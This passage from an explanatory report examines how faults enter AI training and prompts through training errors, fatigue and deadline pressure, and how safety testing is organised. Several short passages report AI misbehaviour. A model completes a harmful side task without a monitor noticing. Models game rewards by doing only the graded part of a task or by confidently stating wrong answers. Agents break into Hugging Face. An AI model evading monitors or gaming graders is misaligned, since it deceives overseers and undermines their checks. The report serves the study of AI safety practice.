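Anthropic said it had previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. The revised figures may therefore also be too low.

The effect on the models is uncertain. In April, Anthropic reported a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without revealing it to a monitor. When the models wrote long reasoning, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. Anthropic thought it plausible that the leak had contributed to the increase. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company believed the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning.

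*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is an outside view from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for reasoning text). The article offers an openly speculative explanation, suggesting that many teams were writing training tasks in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. This explanation does not involve tired or hurried staff.

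Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that 100 random examples include at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At 8% that chance is over 99.9%, though the inspector must know what to look for. At 0.2% it falls to 18%, and at 0.01% to 1%, so rare errors call for an automatic test. Redwood Research proposes one that alters only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It also acknowledges that errors are harder to catch before the first large training run, when a team may not yet have a representative sample of its tasks.

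Anthropic checks its training tasks in advance for rewards that conflict with the instructions or that a model could earn by cheating. It found and fixed many problems this way but missed others, and it has not measured how well the process works. It has measured part of a second check, a monitor that examines episodes during training. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The examples it missed included cases where the model did only the graded part of a task, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The roughly 10% missed is about the closest anyone has come to publishing a value of m for reward faults, but it covers only kinds of cheating that Anthropic already knew about.

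### Finding the cause and taking it back

Ablating a prompt line only requires rerunning the evaluations, but ablating a reward signal requires retraining the model without it, which takes far more time and computing power. Teams therefore often look for indirect evidence of a signal's effect.

OpenAI first clearly noticed ChatGPT's goblin habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. No evaluation score had dropped, and the rise did not seem alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff then found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. They compared answers to the same training tasks with and without goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for nerdy style tended to score the answers with goblins higher.

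The reward had applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit of mentioning goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded quirk, especially when developers reuse the model's own answers as examples for it to imitate. Some answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, some of those became training examples, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as signs of the same habit.

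By then, correcting the reward was not enough. The fault had spread from the scoring code into the training data, so OpenAI also had to filter the creatures out of that data. Reasoning habits can spread the same way. Anthropic started Opus 4.6 on reasoning text written by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, so an error in one model's reward may affect later models that never trained on that reward.

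Returning to an older model also discards the good changes made since, whereas an editor can delete one bad line from a prompt and keep the rest. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, it gave up whatever was good in the update, including the fresher data.

A training fault is easiest to undo before the model is finished. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used examples that began with bad behaviour and were meant to teach the model to admit it. A bug in the weights given to training examples, not reward signals, meant that the model also learned to imitate the bad behaviour. An early version became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful behaviour that someone had written into its side of a conversation. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty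 data. A team due to launch in a few days would not have had time to do that.

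## What lack of sleep does to the person making the change

None of the companies discussed above has blamed its faults on a tired employee, and nobody seems to have tested how lack of sleep affects the way people write prompts, behaviour documents or rewards. The evidence comes from one experiment on student programmers, laboratory tests of attention and memory, and hospitals.

People can be tired for several reasons. They may have missed a night's sleep and been awake for roughly 24 hours, or they may have slept five or six hours a night for weeks, perhaps without missing a night. A long day of demanding work can also tire someone who slept well. Anyone awake at 4 AM is near the low point of the body's daily rhythm, even after sleeping well the previous afternoon. An engineer who edits a prompt at that hour in the last week before a launch may be tired for all these reasons, or only because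 of the hour.

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports an experiment in which volunteers had several nights of shortened sleep and then went without sleep altogether. Their ratings of their own alertness sank steadily over the short nights and fell sharply during the first day and night without sleep. The next day the ratings recovered slightly, even though the volunteers had been awake for longer, probably because of the body clock. An engineer who waits from 4 AM until late morning to make an edit may therefore gain a little even without going to bed, though sleep would help far more.

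### The one experiment on programmers

Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *Need for Sleep*, recruited 45 final-year computing students at the University of Basilicata in Italy. Of these, 23 agreed to stay up all night and 22 slept as usual. At nine in the morning, both groups had 90 minutes to write a small program that turns English into Pig Latin, a word game with rules such as moving a word's opening consonants to its end. On average, the rested students' programs passed 28.6% of the researchers' 13 hidden checks, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14.4%.

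The second average covers only 15 of the 23 sleepless students. All 23 had taken a ten-minute reaction test on an earlier, rested day and repeated it on the morning of the experiment. The researchers excluded eight who had improved on at least one measure, in case they had slept after all. With those eight included, the average was 15.1%, so the exclusion made little difference.

The sleepless students' code was half the quality, but it failed only about a fifth more checks, 86% against 71%. A check failed if the code was wrong or if the student never reached that part of the task. The sleepless students completed fewer bursts of development work, 4.3 on average against 7.6. That difference fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance, but it suggests that some of the gap in quality was due to slowness. Neither measure shows how likely a change is to contain a fault, because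 both count unfinished work, which a developer can usually recognize and hold back.

The editing logs come closer to measuring carelessness. Sleepless students corrected about 54% more syntax slips, relative to everything else they did. Fucci and colleagues chose this comparison only after looking at the data, so the result needs to be replicated. The Java compiler catches most such slips, but system prompts have no similar check to catch a missing "not".

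The students also chose which group to join, because the law and university rules did not allow the researchers to pay students or require them to stay awake. The sleepless group was about two years older. Its grades and programming experience were similar to the rested group's, but people who volunteer to miss a night's sleep may differ in other ways. All the students were novices, with an average of half a year's professional work. The sleepless students had been awake for almost 21 hours on average, longer than on an ordinary late evening, while the "rested" ones had slept only 6.5 hours. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from small to very large.

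Lack of sleep might impair an experienced engineer changing one line of a familiar prompt less than a student writing a program from scratch, because the engineer's task is easier. But the student had examples of correct output to check against, and an engineer writing an instruction about tone has none.

### Attention, memory and changing one's mind

More research has measured the individual abilities that such work requires. These studies usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the sleepless and rested groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The groups overlap almost completely at an effect size of 0.2, while at 0.8 the average sleepless person does worse than nearly four in five rested people.

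*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles. The largest effect was on lapses of simple attention, in which a person waiting for a signal fails to respond in time (effect size 0.78). The effect on accuracy in reasoning tests was 0.13, which could be due to chance. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used very short smartphone tests, also found the largest effect in simple attention.

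*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 years of experiments in which people missed at least one whole night of sleep. People who missed the night before learning something remembered it less well, with an effect size of 0.62. When they missed sleep after learning it, the effect size was 0.28. Both figures are probably too high. Newbury and colleagues found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and most of the experiments were too small to measure the effect reliably.

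Results are less consistent for working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Most of the experiments listed in *The Common Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Human Long-Term Memory* found that sleepless people were slower or less accurate, but one with 44 participants found no difference. García, Del Angel and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, tested 12 students after 24 hours awake and found no significant change in working-memory storage or in the ability to switch between rules. The score for inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response, fell from 93.8 to 87.5. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the other abilities.

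Two experiments with more demanding tasks did find that sleepless people had trouble changing course. Harrison and Horne (1999), in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making*, had ten people play a marketing game twice, once after normal sleep and once after 32 to 36 hours awake. The market kept changing during the game. Without sleep, the players repeated moves that had stopped working and struggled to recognize that the market had changed, and their play collapsed. However, they did as well without sleep as with it on a test of critical reasoning about written passages.

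In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Whitney and colleagues used a simpler task to look for the mechanism. They kept 13 volunteers awake for 62 hours and let 13 others sleep. Volunteers learned from wins and losses which numbers to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. The rested volunteers noticed and adjusted. The sleep-deprived volunteers had great difficulty adjusting, and their bodies also reacted less to the feedback. Both experiments were small and involved more sleep loss than almost anyone has at work, but in both, sleep-deprived people struggled to adjust when the situation changed.

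Editing a specification uses some of these abilities more than others:

| Ability | Effect of lost sleep | Use in editing a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Steady attention | Large: 0.78 (Lim and Dinges) | Reading hundreds of lines for one that conflicts with the new instruction |
| Learning new facts | Medium: 0.62 (Newbury and colleagues) | Remembering test results and colleagues' objections from earlier that night |
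| Holding back an automatic response | Score down from 93.8 to 87.5 (García and colleagues) | Resisting the first wording that seems to work |
| Revising a plan after bad news | Severe, after 32 hours or more (Harrison and Horne; Whitney and colleagues) | Giving up a fix when an evaluation gets worse |
| Reasoning from a complete set of facts | Small or none: 0.13 (Lim and Dinges) | Working out what a single sentence implies |

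A tired author may therefore write a sensible sentence and defend it well, but still miss a contradiction 800 lines earlier. The danger is greater if the fix fails its tests. An author who cannot abandon an idea will probably add another sentence to make it work, and prompts already grow this way. Setting a reward weight may be safer in this respect because it is a single number, but interpreting the training results afterwards depends heavily on feedback.

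### Seventeen hours awake, and two weeks of short nights

Most people who work late have missed only part of a night's sleep. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) tested the same people on a computer task of hand-eye coordination, once during 28 hours awake and once while they drank alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, their performance had fallen as far as it did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. After 24 hours, it matched a level of about 0.10%, which is above the limit in every American state.

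Someone who gets up at 7 AM has been awake for 17 hours at midnight. The comparison with drunkenness gives a sense of scale, but only for the skill of following a moving target. That skill depends on steady attention, the ability that suffers most from lost sleep, and nobody has compared sleepless and drunk people at writing instructions. The test also cannot separate the effect of hours awake from that of the time of night, because anyone who gets up in the morning and stays awake for 24 hours finishes near the body's daily low point.

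The effects of short nights accumulate. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 volunteers either to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights or to three days without sleep. Attention and working memory worsened throughout the two weeks in those allowed four or six hours in bed. By the end, their deficits were as large as those of people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep.

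The volunteers mostly didn't notice their decline. They rated themselves sleepier after the first few short nights, but after that their ratings rose only slightly while their performance continued to fall. The sleepless students in Italy were more aware of their difficulties, and one told the researchers, "I easily had doubts about pieces of code which I would otherwise grasp." People can tell that something is wrong after a whole night awake, but after two weeks of six-hour nights they may feel they have adapted. If a manager asks whether anyone is too tired to make the change, an engineer who stayed up last night is therefore more likely to say yes than one who has slept badly since the start of the month.

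Fucci and colleagues cite an analysis, done outside the laboratory, of over 31,000 people's sleep, recorded by wearable devices, and their typing and clicking speed in the Bing search engine. One night of less than six hours' sleep slowed responses by up to 4%, and full recovery from two such nights in a row could take six days. The slowdown is small, and typing and clicking speed is very different from judgement, but the recovery time matters for planning. A team that sleeps badly on Monday and Tuesday may not be fully recovered for a launch on Friday, even if everyone goes home early on Wednesday.

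People also differ in how well they cope with lack of sleep. Mathew, Strayer and colleagues (2021) studied this in healthy young men (*Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*). A team can't tell from a laboratory average which of its members has become unreliable, and that person's own opinion doesn't help much either.

### Decision fatigue

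"Decision fatigue" is the popular idea that making many decisions in a row tires people, so that they choose worse, or more lazily, even if they have slept well. If this effect were strong, a team that had spent all day settling small questions before a launch should not decide anything important that evening.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The proposed explanation was that tired judges fall back on the easy choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

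That explanation requires the order of the cases to be effectively random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that it was not, since prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last in a session. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that ordinary planning could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce a run of refusals. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) report in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most critics argued the effect was exaggerated, and that a later, unpublished replication found a weaker effect.

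Studies in other fields have since reported similar patterns. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes the well-known finding that family doctors prescribe more antibiotics as their shift goes on. The usual interpretation is that writing a prescription is easier than explaining to a patient why none is needed. But Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers can find such an explanation for almost any trend, and few researchers had said in advance which choice would count as the easier one.

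To avoid this problem, Andersson and colleagues registered their predictions before they had access to the data. They studied records of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone service, where nurses judge how urgently callers need care. They expected tired nurses to play it safe by rating calls as more urgent, and to rely more often on their own most common rating for that kind of complaint.

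For a few hours each afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, and the system assigned calls to both more or less at random. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Their judgements were almost the same, with an effect size of 0.05 for urgency. Judgements made just before and just after a break differed slightly, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

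In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8 AM, 19.3% at 6 PM and 21.1% at midnight. This rise is probably another case of selection bias, although it looks like decision fatigue. Different people call at different times, for instance because local clinics have closed.

The Swedish study also has limits. Software guided the nurses through each call, most shifts lasted only six to eight hours, and nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt. The researchers measured whether judgements shifted, not whether they were correct. One of the articles reviewed in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* examined 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts and found that accuracy was lower when analysts issued many forecasts in a day. However, analysts choose the order of their work and may leave difficult companies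 until last.

There is therefore little reason to ban edits at the end of a normal working day just because the team has made many decisions. But if the day runs to 17 hours, the evidence on wakefulness applies.

### Hours worked at AI laboratories

Journalists have reported very long hours at the companies that build these systems, though their figures come from interviews, not time records. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that top AI researchers were working 100 hours a week, but added that this seemed limited to a small group of highly paid specialists. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, drawing on the same story, quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who said they were "trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Orosz's *The Pulse #142* (2025) found that weeks of 80 hours or more were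 becoming normal at smaller companies.

The BBC interviewed current and former staff the following summer. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said major pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks and went in at weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI company, except in the intense periods around a release. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC. Most of the accounts are anonymous, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, so the interviews do not show how many hours a typical employee works.

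None of these reports includes how much anyone slept, but the hours in a week partly limit what was possible. A week has 168 hours, and sleeping eight hours a night takes 56, which leaves 112 for work and everything else.

| Hours worked per week | Left per day for everything else, after 8 hours' sleep | Left per day, after 6 hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 70 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 90 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
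| 100 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Someone who works 70 hours a week can sleep eight hours a night and still have six hours a day for meals, travel and family. At 100 hours, less than two hours a day would remain, so most people would presumably sleep less. Several weeks at that pace would resemble the six-hour condition in Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, with the same risk that people feel fine while impaired. Since the longest hours seem to come just before releases, people making late changes are more likely than usual to be short of sleep. Their reviewers probably are too, and may miss more faults as a result.

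### Whether shorter hours reduce errors

No AI company has published a trial of shorter working hours, but hospitals have run several, because junior doctors used to routinely work shifts of 24 hours or more.

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared a traditional schedule for interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school, with one that had fewer weekly hours and no shifts of 24 hours or more. Observers followed the interns, who made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule. Diagnosis is more like finding a fault in a specification than most of an intern's work is, because it depends on revising a first impression as results come in.

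Later, much larger trials found no such benefit for patients. In a trial of 117 American surgical training programmes, Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) let some hospitals waive the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones. Silber and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial in 63 internal-medicine programmes and found that flexible rules did not lead to meaningfully more deaths within 30 days.

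These results conflict less than they seem to. The larger trials limited both groups to 80 hours a week, averaged over several weeks, so they tested the length of shifts and not very long weeks. They also counted deaths and complications, whereas Landrigan and colleagues counted errors. In a hospital, nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of a junior doctor's mistakes before they harm anyone, so fatigue can cause more errors without visibly changing the number of deaths. Equally strong checks at an AI company might also keep tired authors' mistakes from causing harm, but not when a late change skips some of those checks.

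In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), Landrigan and colleagues tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units. This time the junior doctors made more serious errors on the shorter schedule, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the longer one. Errors fell in one unit, stayed about the same in two and rose in three.

Workload seems to explain much of this. Each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule, compared with 6.7 on the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter schedule no longer had more errors. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which one doctor passes patients to another and may leave something out. A similar problem can arise when an engineer goes home at ten and a colleague has to finish a half-tested prompt without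 knowing why each line is there.

People who are short of sleep usually turn to caffeine, which helps to some extent. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* combined trials on sleep-deprived military personnel and found that caffeine improved performance on complex tasks, such as logical reasoning and learning, with an effect size of 0.54 compared with a placebo. Because the people given the placebo were also short of sleep, this result does not show that caffeine makes up for the lost sleep. Someone who has caffeine at midnight may also sleep worse before the next day's work.

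A limit on hours is more likely to help if the company also adds people or drops some of the work. If it sends engineers home at eight but keeps the same launch date and list of changes, they will be better rested but have less time for each edit. Results from the children's intensive care units suggest that trading time for rest in this way can leave the error rate no better, or make it worse. Moving a non-urgent edit to the next morning avoids the problem if the launch can wait. An urgent repair is better handled by a rested colleague on a night shift who knows the prompt.

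## What deadline pressure does to the work

Even rested engineers can run out of time, and people who decide faster tend to make worse decisions, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers on how time pressure affects programmers, and they mention that biologists have seen the same trade-off in ants and bumblebees.

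Suppose, as an invented example, that each careful reading of a long prompt reveals half of the conflicts still in it. An editor with time for four readings misses about 6% of the conflicts, while an editor with time for only two misses 25%, or four times as many. The hurried editor still gets more done per hour, finding an average of 37.5% of the conflicts in each reading compared with 23%, because more conflicts remain to be found in the early readings.

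Some pressure can also help. According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, an early twentieth-century psychological theory, performance rises with pressure up to a point and then falls. A deadline may stop an author from polishing a sentence that already works. The kind of pressure may matter too. Researchers distinguish challenges, such as an urgent need for the team to succeed, from hindrances, such as an impossible schedule or constant switching between tasks. A team can easily face both in the week before a launch.

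### What people leave out

People who cannot work much faster save time by leaving things out, and checking is likely to be one of them. Kuutila and colleagues describe a survey of 226 people in which 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, making it the most common answer. Developers in other studies said they cut back on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. In a study of 31 developers at four companies, the developers avoided programming in pairs when a release was near, so no second person was watching for mistakes as they wrote code.

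People working to a deadline also write less down. Software designers most often gave lack of time or money as their reason for not recording why they had made a choice. Skipping the record saves minutes now, but someone else loses more time later. Chakrabarti found that prompt writers rarely record their reasons either.

Asking other people also takes time. Testers and developers talk less under pressure, and at one company that had tried to involve users in design, developers lost contact with them when the schedule tightened. Losing such contact could be harmful when working on an AI specification, because the only warning of a problem may be vague, like the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

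People under deadline pressure also pay less attention to alternatives. In an eye-tracking experiment, people choosing software to buy under a time limit concentrated on the main headings, while those without a limit put more effort into details. The hurried group searched for information best when they also had to justify their choice in writing. At an internet start-up that a researcher observed for 19 months, the decision-making board began to ignore valid objections because speed had become more important than making good decisions. At a telecoms company, at least 12 teams each made the same cheap patch to protect their budgets, and nobody fixed the underlying problem. Adding a line to a prompt to cover up a fault in the reward is the same kind of patch.

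None of these studies establishes which of these things people drop first. Many also rely on developers' own accounts, and a developer who skips reviews out of dislike may blame the deadline.

In two experiments, pressure made people more willing to report bad news and less inclined to continue with a troubled software project. Sleep-deprived people tended to stick with a failing plan, so a hurried but rested author may abandon a bad fix sooner than a tired one with plenty of time. However, the tasks were very different, and nobody has directly compared the effects of pressure and sleep loss.

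### Measured effects on speed and quality

Among the studies that measured results, Kuutila and colleagues counted nine in which time pressure lowered quality and three in which it improved quality. Time pressure made work more efficient in seven studies, more efficient only up to a point in two, and less efficient in another two. The tally includes the direction of each result even when it could easily be due to chance, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The table lists some of the individual results.

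| Work studied | Effect of pressure on speed | Effect of pressure on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Manual software testing by 130 students | More defects found per hour | Fewer defects found in total |
| Review of written requirements by students | More defects found per hour | Slightly fewer found, possibly by chance |
| Writing test cases, by students | Better score per hour | No clear change |
| Writing database queries | No gain | Fewer correct queries, clearly so only in the simple task |
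| 66 company projects, tight schedules | Projects finished sooner | More defects for the size of the project |
| Company projects with expedited schedules | Not measured | No clear increase in defects |

In the manual testing experiment, the researchers also calculated the effect of pooling the findings of several hurried testers. Together, the hurried testers would have found about as many defects as testers with more time for 59% less effort, or 71% more defects for the same effort, though someone would have had to remove the duplicates. An hour of hurried testing was therefore no worse than an hour of unhurried testing, and Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls under pressure mainly because people spend less time on the work. A team with one evening left might do better to have four people test a prompt for an hour each than to have one person test it for four hours.

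Moderate pressure may do no harm in some companies. The study of expedited schedules took place at a firm with standardised, documented working methods, and another study, of projects with the highest rating for such methods, found only a weak link between tight schedules and defects. Perhaps these methods made it harder to skip a check, but neither study tested that. In the 66 company projects, budget pressure shortened the work up to a point and then lengthened it. Projects with tighter budgets also had fewer defects, although this is a simple correlation that does not account for project difficulty. A survey of software teams found that pressure was purely beneficial where leaders managed the pace closely, for example by setting interim milestones. In other teams, it helped up to a point and then hurt.

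Other company records, however, link time pressure to more defects. In a study of projects spread over several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. The researcher measured pressure by the number of tasks under way at once, so distraction may explain part of the difference. At a second telecoms company, an analysis attributed 40% of all defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for faulty algorithms but only 17% for functions that were missing or did the wrong thing. Errors in reward code are closer to faulty algorithms, because a reversed sign or a badly scaled score is a calculation error, and the program can still appear to work.

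Selection bias affects the company figures, because managers do not set tight deadlines at random. The experiments avoid this problem, but they mostly used students new to the task. In an accounting study, professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse, so experience may matter a good deal.

### Multipliers from nuclear power

Safety engineers have tried to quantify the combined effect of hurry and fatigue. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates how likely a nuclear plant operator is to make a mistake. Its 2005 manual sets a base error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for action (carrying it out). The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and written procedures, and multiplies the base rate by a published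 number for each.

Suppose an engineer needs an hour to think through a prompt edit and has 40 minutes. The manual calls two-thirds of the usual time "barely adequate" and multiplies the chance of error by 10. A launch depends on the edit, which counts as high stress and doubles that chance. The engineer has also worked a very long day, which counts as "degraded fitness" and multiplies the chance by another 5. That category also covers illness and drowsiness from medicine.

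Simple multiplication gives 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 1, which would make failure certain. When three or more conditions are bad, the manual therefore uses a correction:

P = bM / [b(M − 1) + 1]

Here b is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. The result is 1 / 1.99, or about 50%.

| Conditions | Combined multiplier | Chance of a wrong decision about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, rested, calm | 1 | 1% |
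| High stress only | 2 | 2% |
| Tired only | 5 | 5% |
| Short of time only | 10 | 10% |
| Short of time and tired | 50 | 50% |
| All three | 100 | 50%, after the correction |

The action of saving the right text in the right place adds another 9%, up from 0.1% in good conditions.

The last two rows are almost equal only because the correction does not apply when there are just two bad conditions. If it did, the chance of error for someone short of time and tired would be 34%. An engineer's actual risk would not depend on which formula the analyst used.

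This method gives time more weight than fatigue. If the engineer waits until morning and has 90 minutes instead of 40, this counts as extra time under the manual, and the base rate is multiplied by 0.1. The added time cuts the estimate by a factor of 100, while a good night's sleep cuts it by a factor of 5. HEART, a British method from the 1980s, gives time much more weight relative to fatigue. Its multiplier is up to 11 for too little time to notice and correct errors, but only 1.1 for disrupted sleep. The two methods use nearly the same multiplier for time pressure, but their multipliers for fatigue differ by a factor of more than four.

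SPAR-H applies its largest multiplier, 50, when the operator has no written procedure for the task. The multipliers for hurry and fatigue are smaller. Many teams probably have no written procedure for changing a sentence about tone.

The numbers have a weak basis even in nuclear power. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, noted that the manual did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. They traced some to an older handbook of error rates at nuclear plants and others to expert judgement. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method from the regulator's staff that estimates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of making a mistake. That distinction would also help with prompts.

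Nobody has validated any of these methods on the writing of prompts or rewards. The base rate of 1% looks too low, because Tafreshipour and colleagues found contradictions alone in 1.2% of prompt changes. The multipliers look too high. The study of projects at several sites found 47% more defects under the greatest pressure, and the sleepless student programmers failed about a fifth more checks than the rested ones. Combined, these results would multiply the risk by about 1.8, not 50. They come from different measures and milder pressure, so 1.8 is no better an estimate of the change in q, the chance that an edit is faulty. But a company that used SPAR-H to decide whether to delay a launch would be relying on a figure that could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

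### Safety testing before model launches

Deadlines have also shortened the testing of AI models, at least at OpenAI, where most of the documented cases come from. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers had only days to evaluate the o3 model in April 2025. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claim to eight staff and outside testers. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the approach "reckless". All three articles draw on the same Financial Times investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

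An earlier case is the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. Anyone invited would have known what result the company expected before the tests were run.

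OpenAI disputed both accounts. It said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* adds that outside testers have received early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards so the testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

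Greater efficiency partly justifies shorter testing periods. A test that took a person a week in 2023 may now run overnight, and testers who have already examined a similar model don't start from nothing, so counting days exaggerates how much testing is lost. But Windows Central also reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Automation speeds up the tests a team has already thought of, but it helps less with finding problems nobody thought to test for.

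Adding days at the end may also be the wrong remedy. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for developers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It would gain business from this, but its point about timing does not depend on that.

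OpenAI has since moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research and three other organisations. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at every stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Spreading the work out should leave less of it for the final week. However, testers lacked access as well as time. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo Research said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,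 reports that Anthropic is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about their independence and the state of the science.

Security worries can delay a launch. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that OpenAI withdrew a planned release in September, which made a delay to GPT-6.1 likely. Those worries were widespread, and it is harder to know what happens when only two or three testers are uneasy and nobody outside the company knows.

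A fixed minimum wait before deployment would take the decision about timing away from people under deadline pressure. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes that a developer should register each new version of a highly capable model with an auditor, then wait before using it internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. The developer would register a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. A late change to the reward would alter the weights and restart the wait, but a team could rewrite the system prompt on the last evening without changing the hash or extending the wait.

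## Whether late code changes contain more defects

Software projects record the date and time of every commit (a saved change to the code). If researchers can tell which commits introduced bugs, they can check whether late commits did so more often. They have done this for commits made late at night and for those made late in a release cycle.

### Tracing a bug to its source

Programmers do not know when they are introducing a bug, so researchers work backwards from the repair. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, introduced the usual method, which others call SZZ after their initials:

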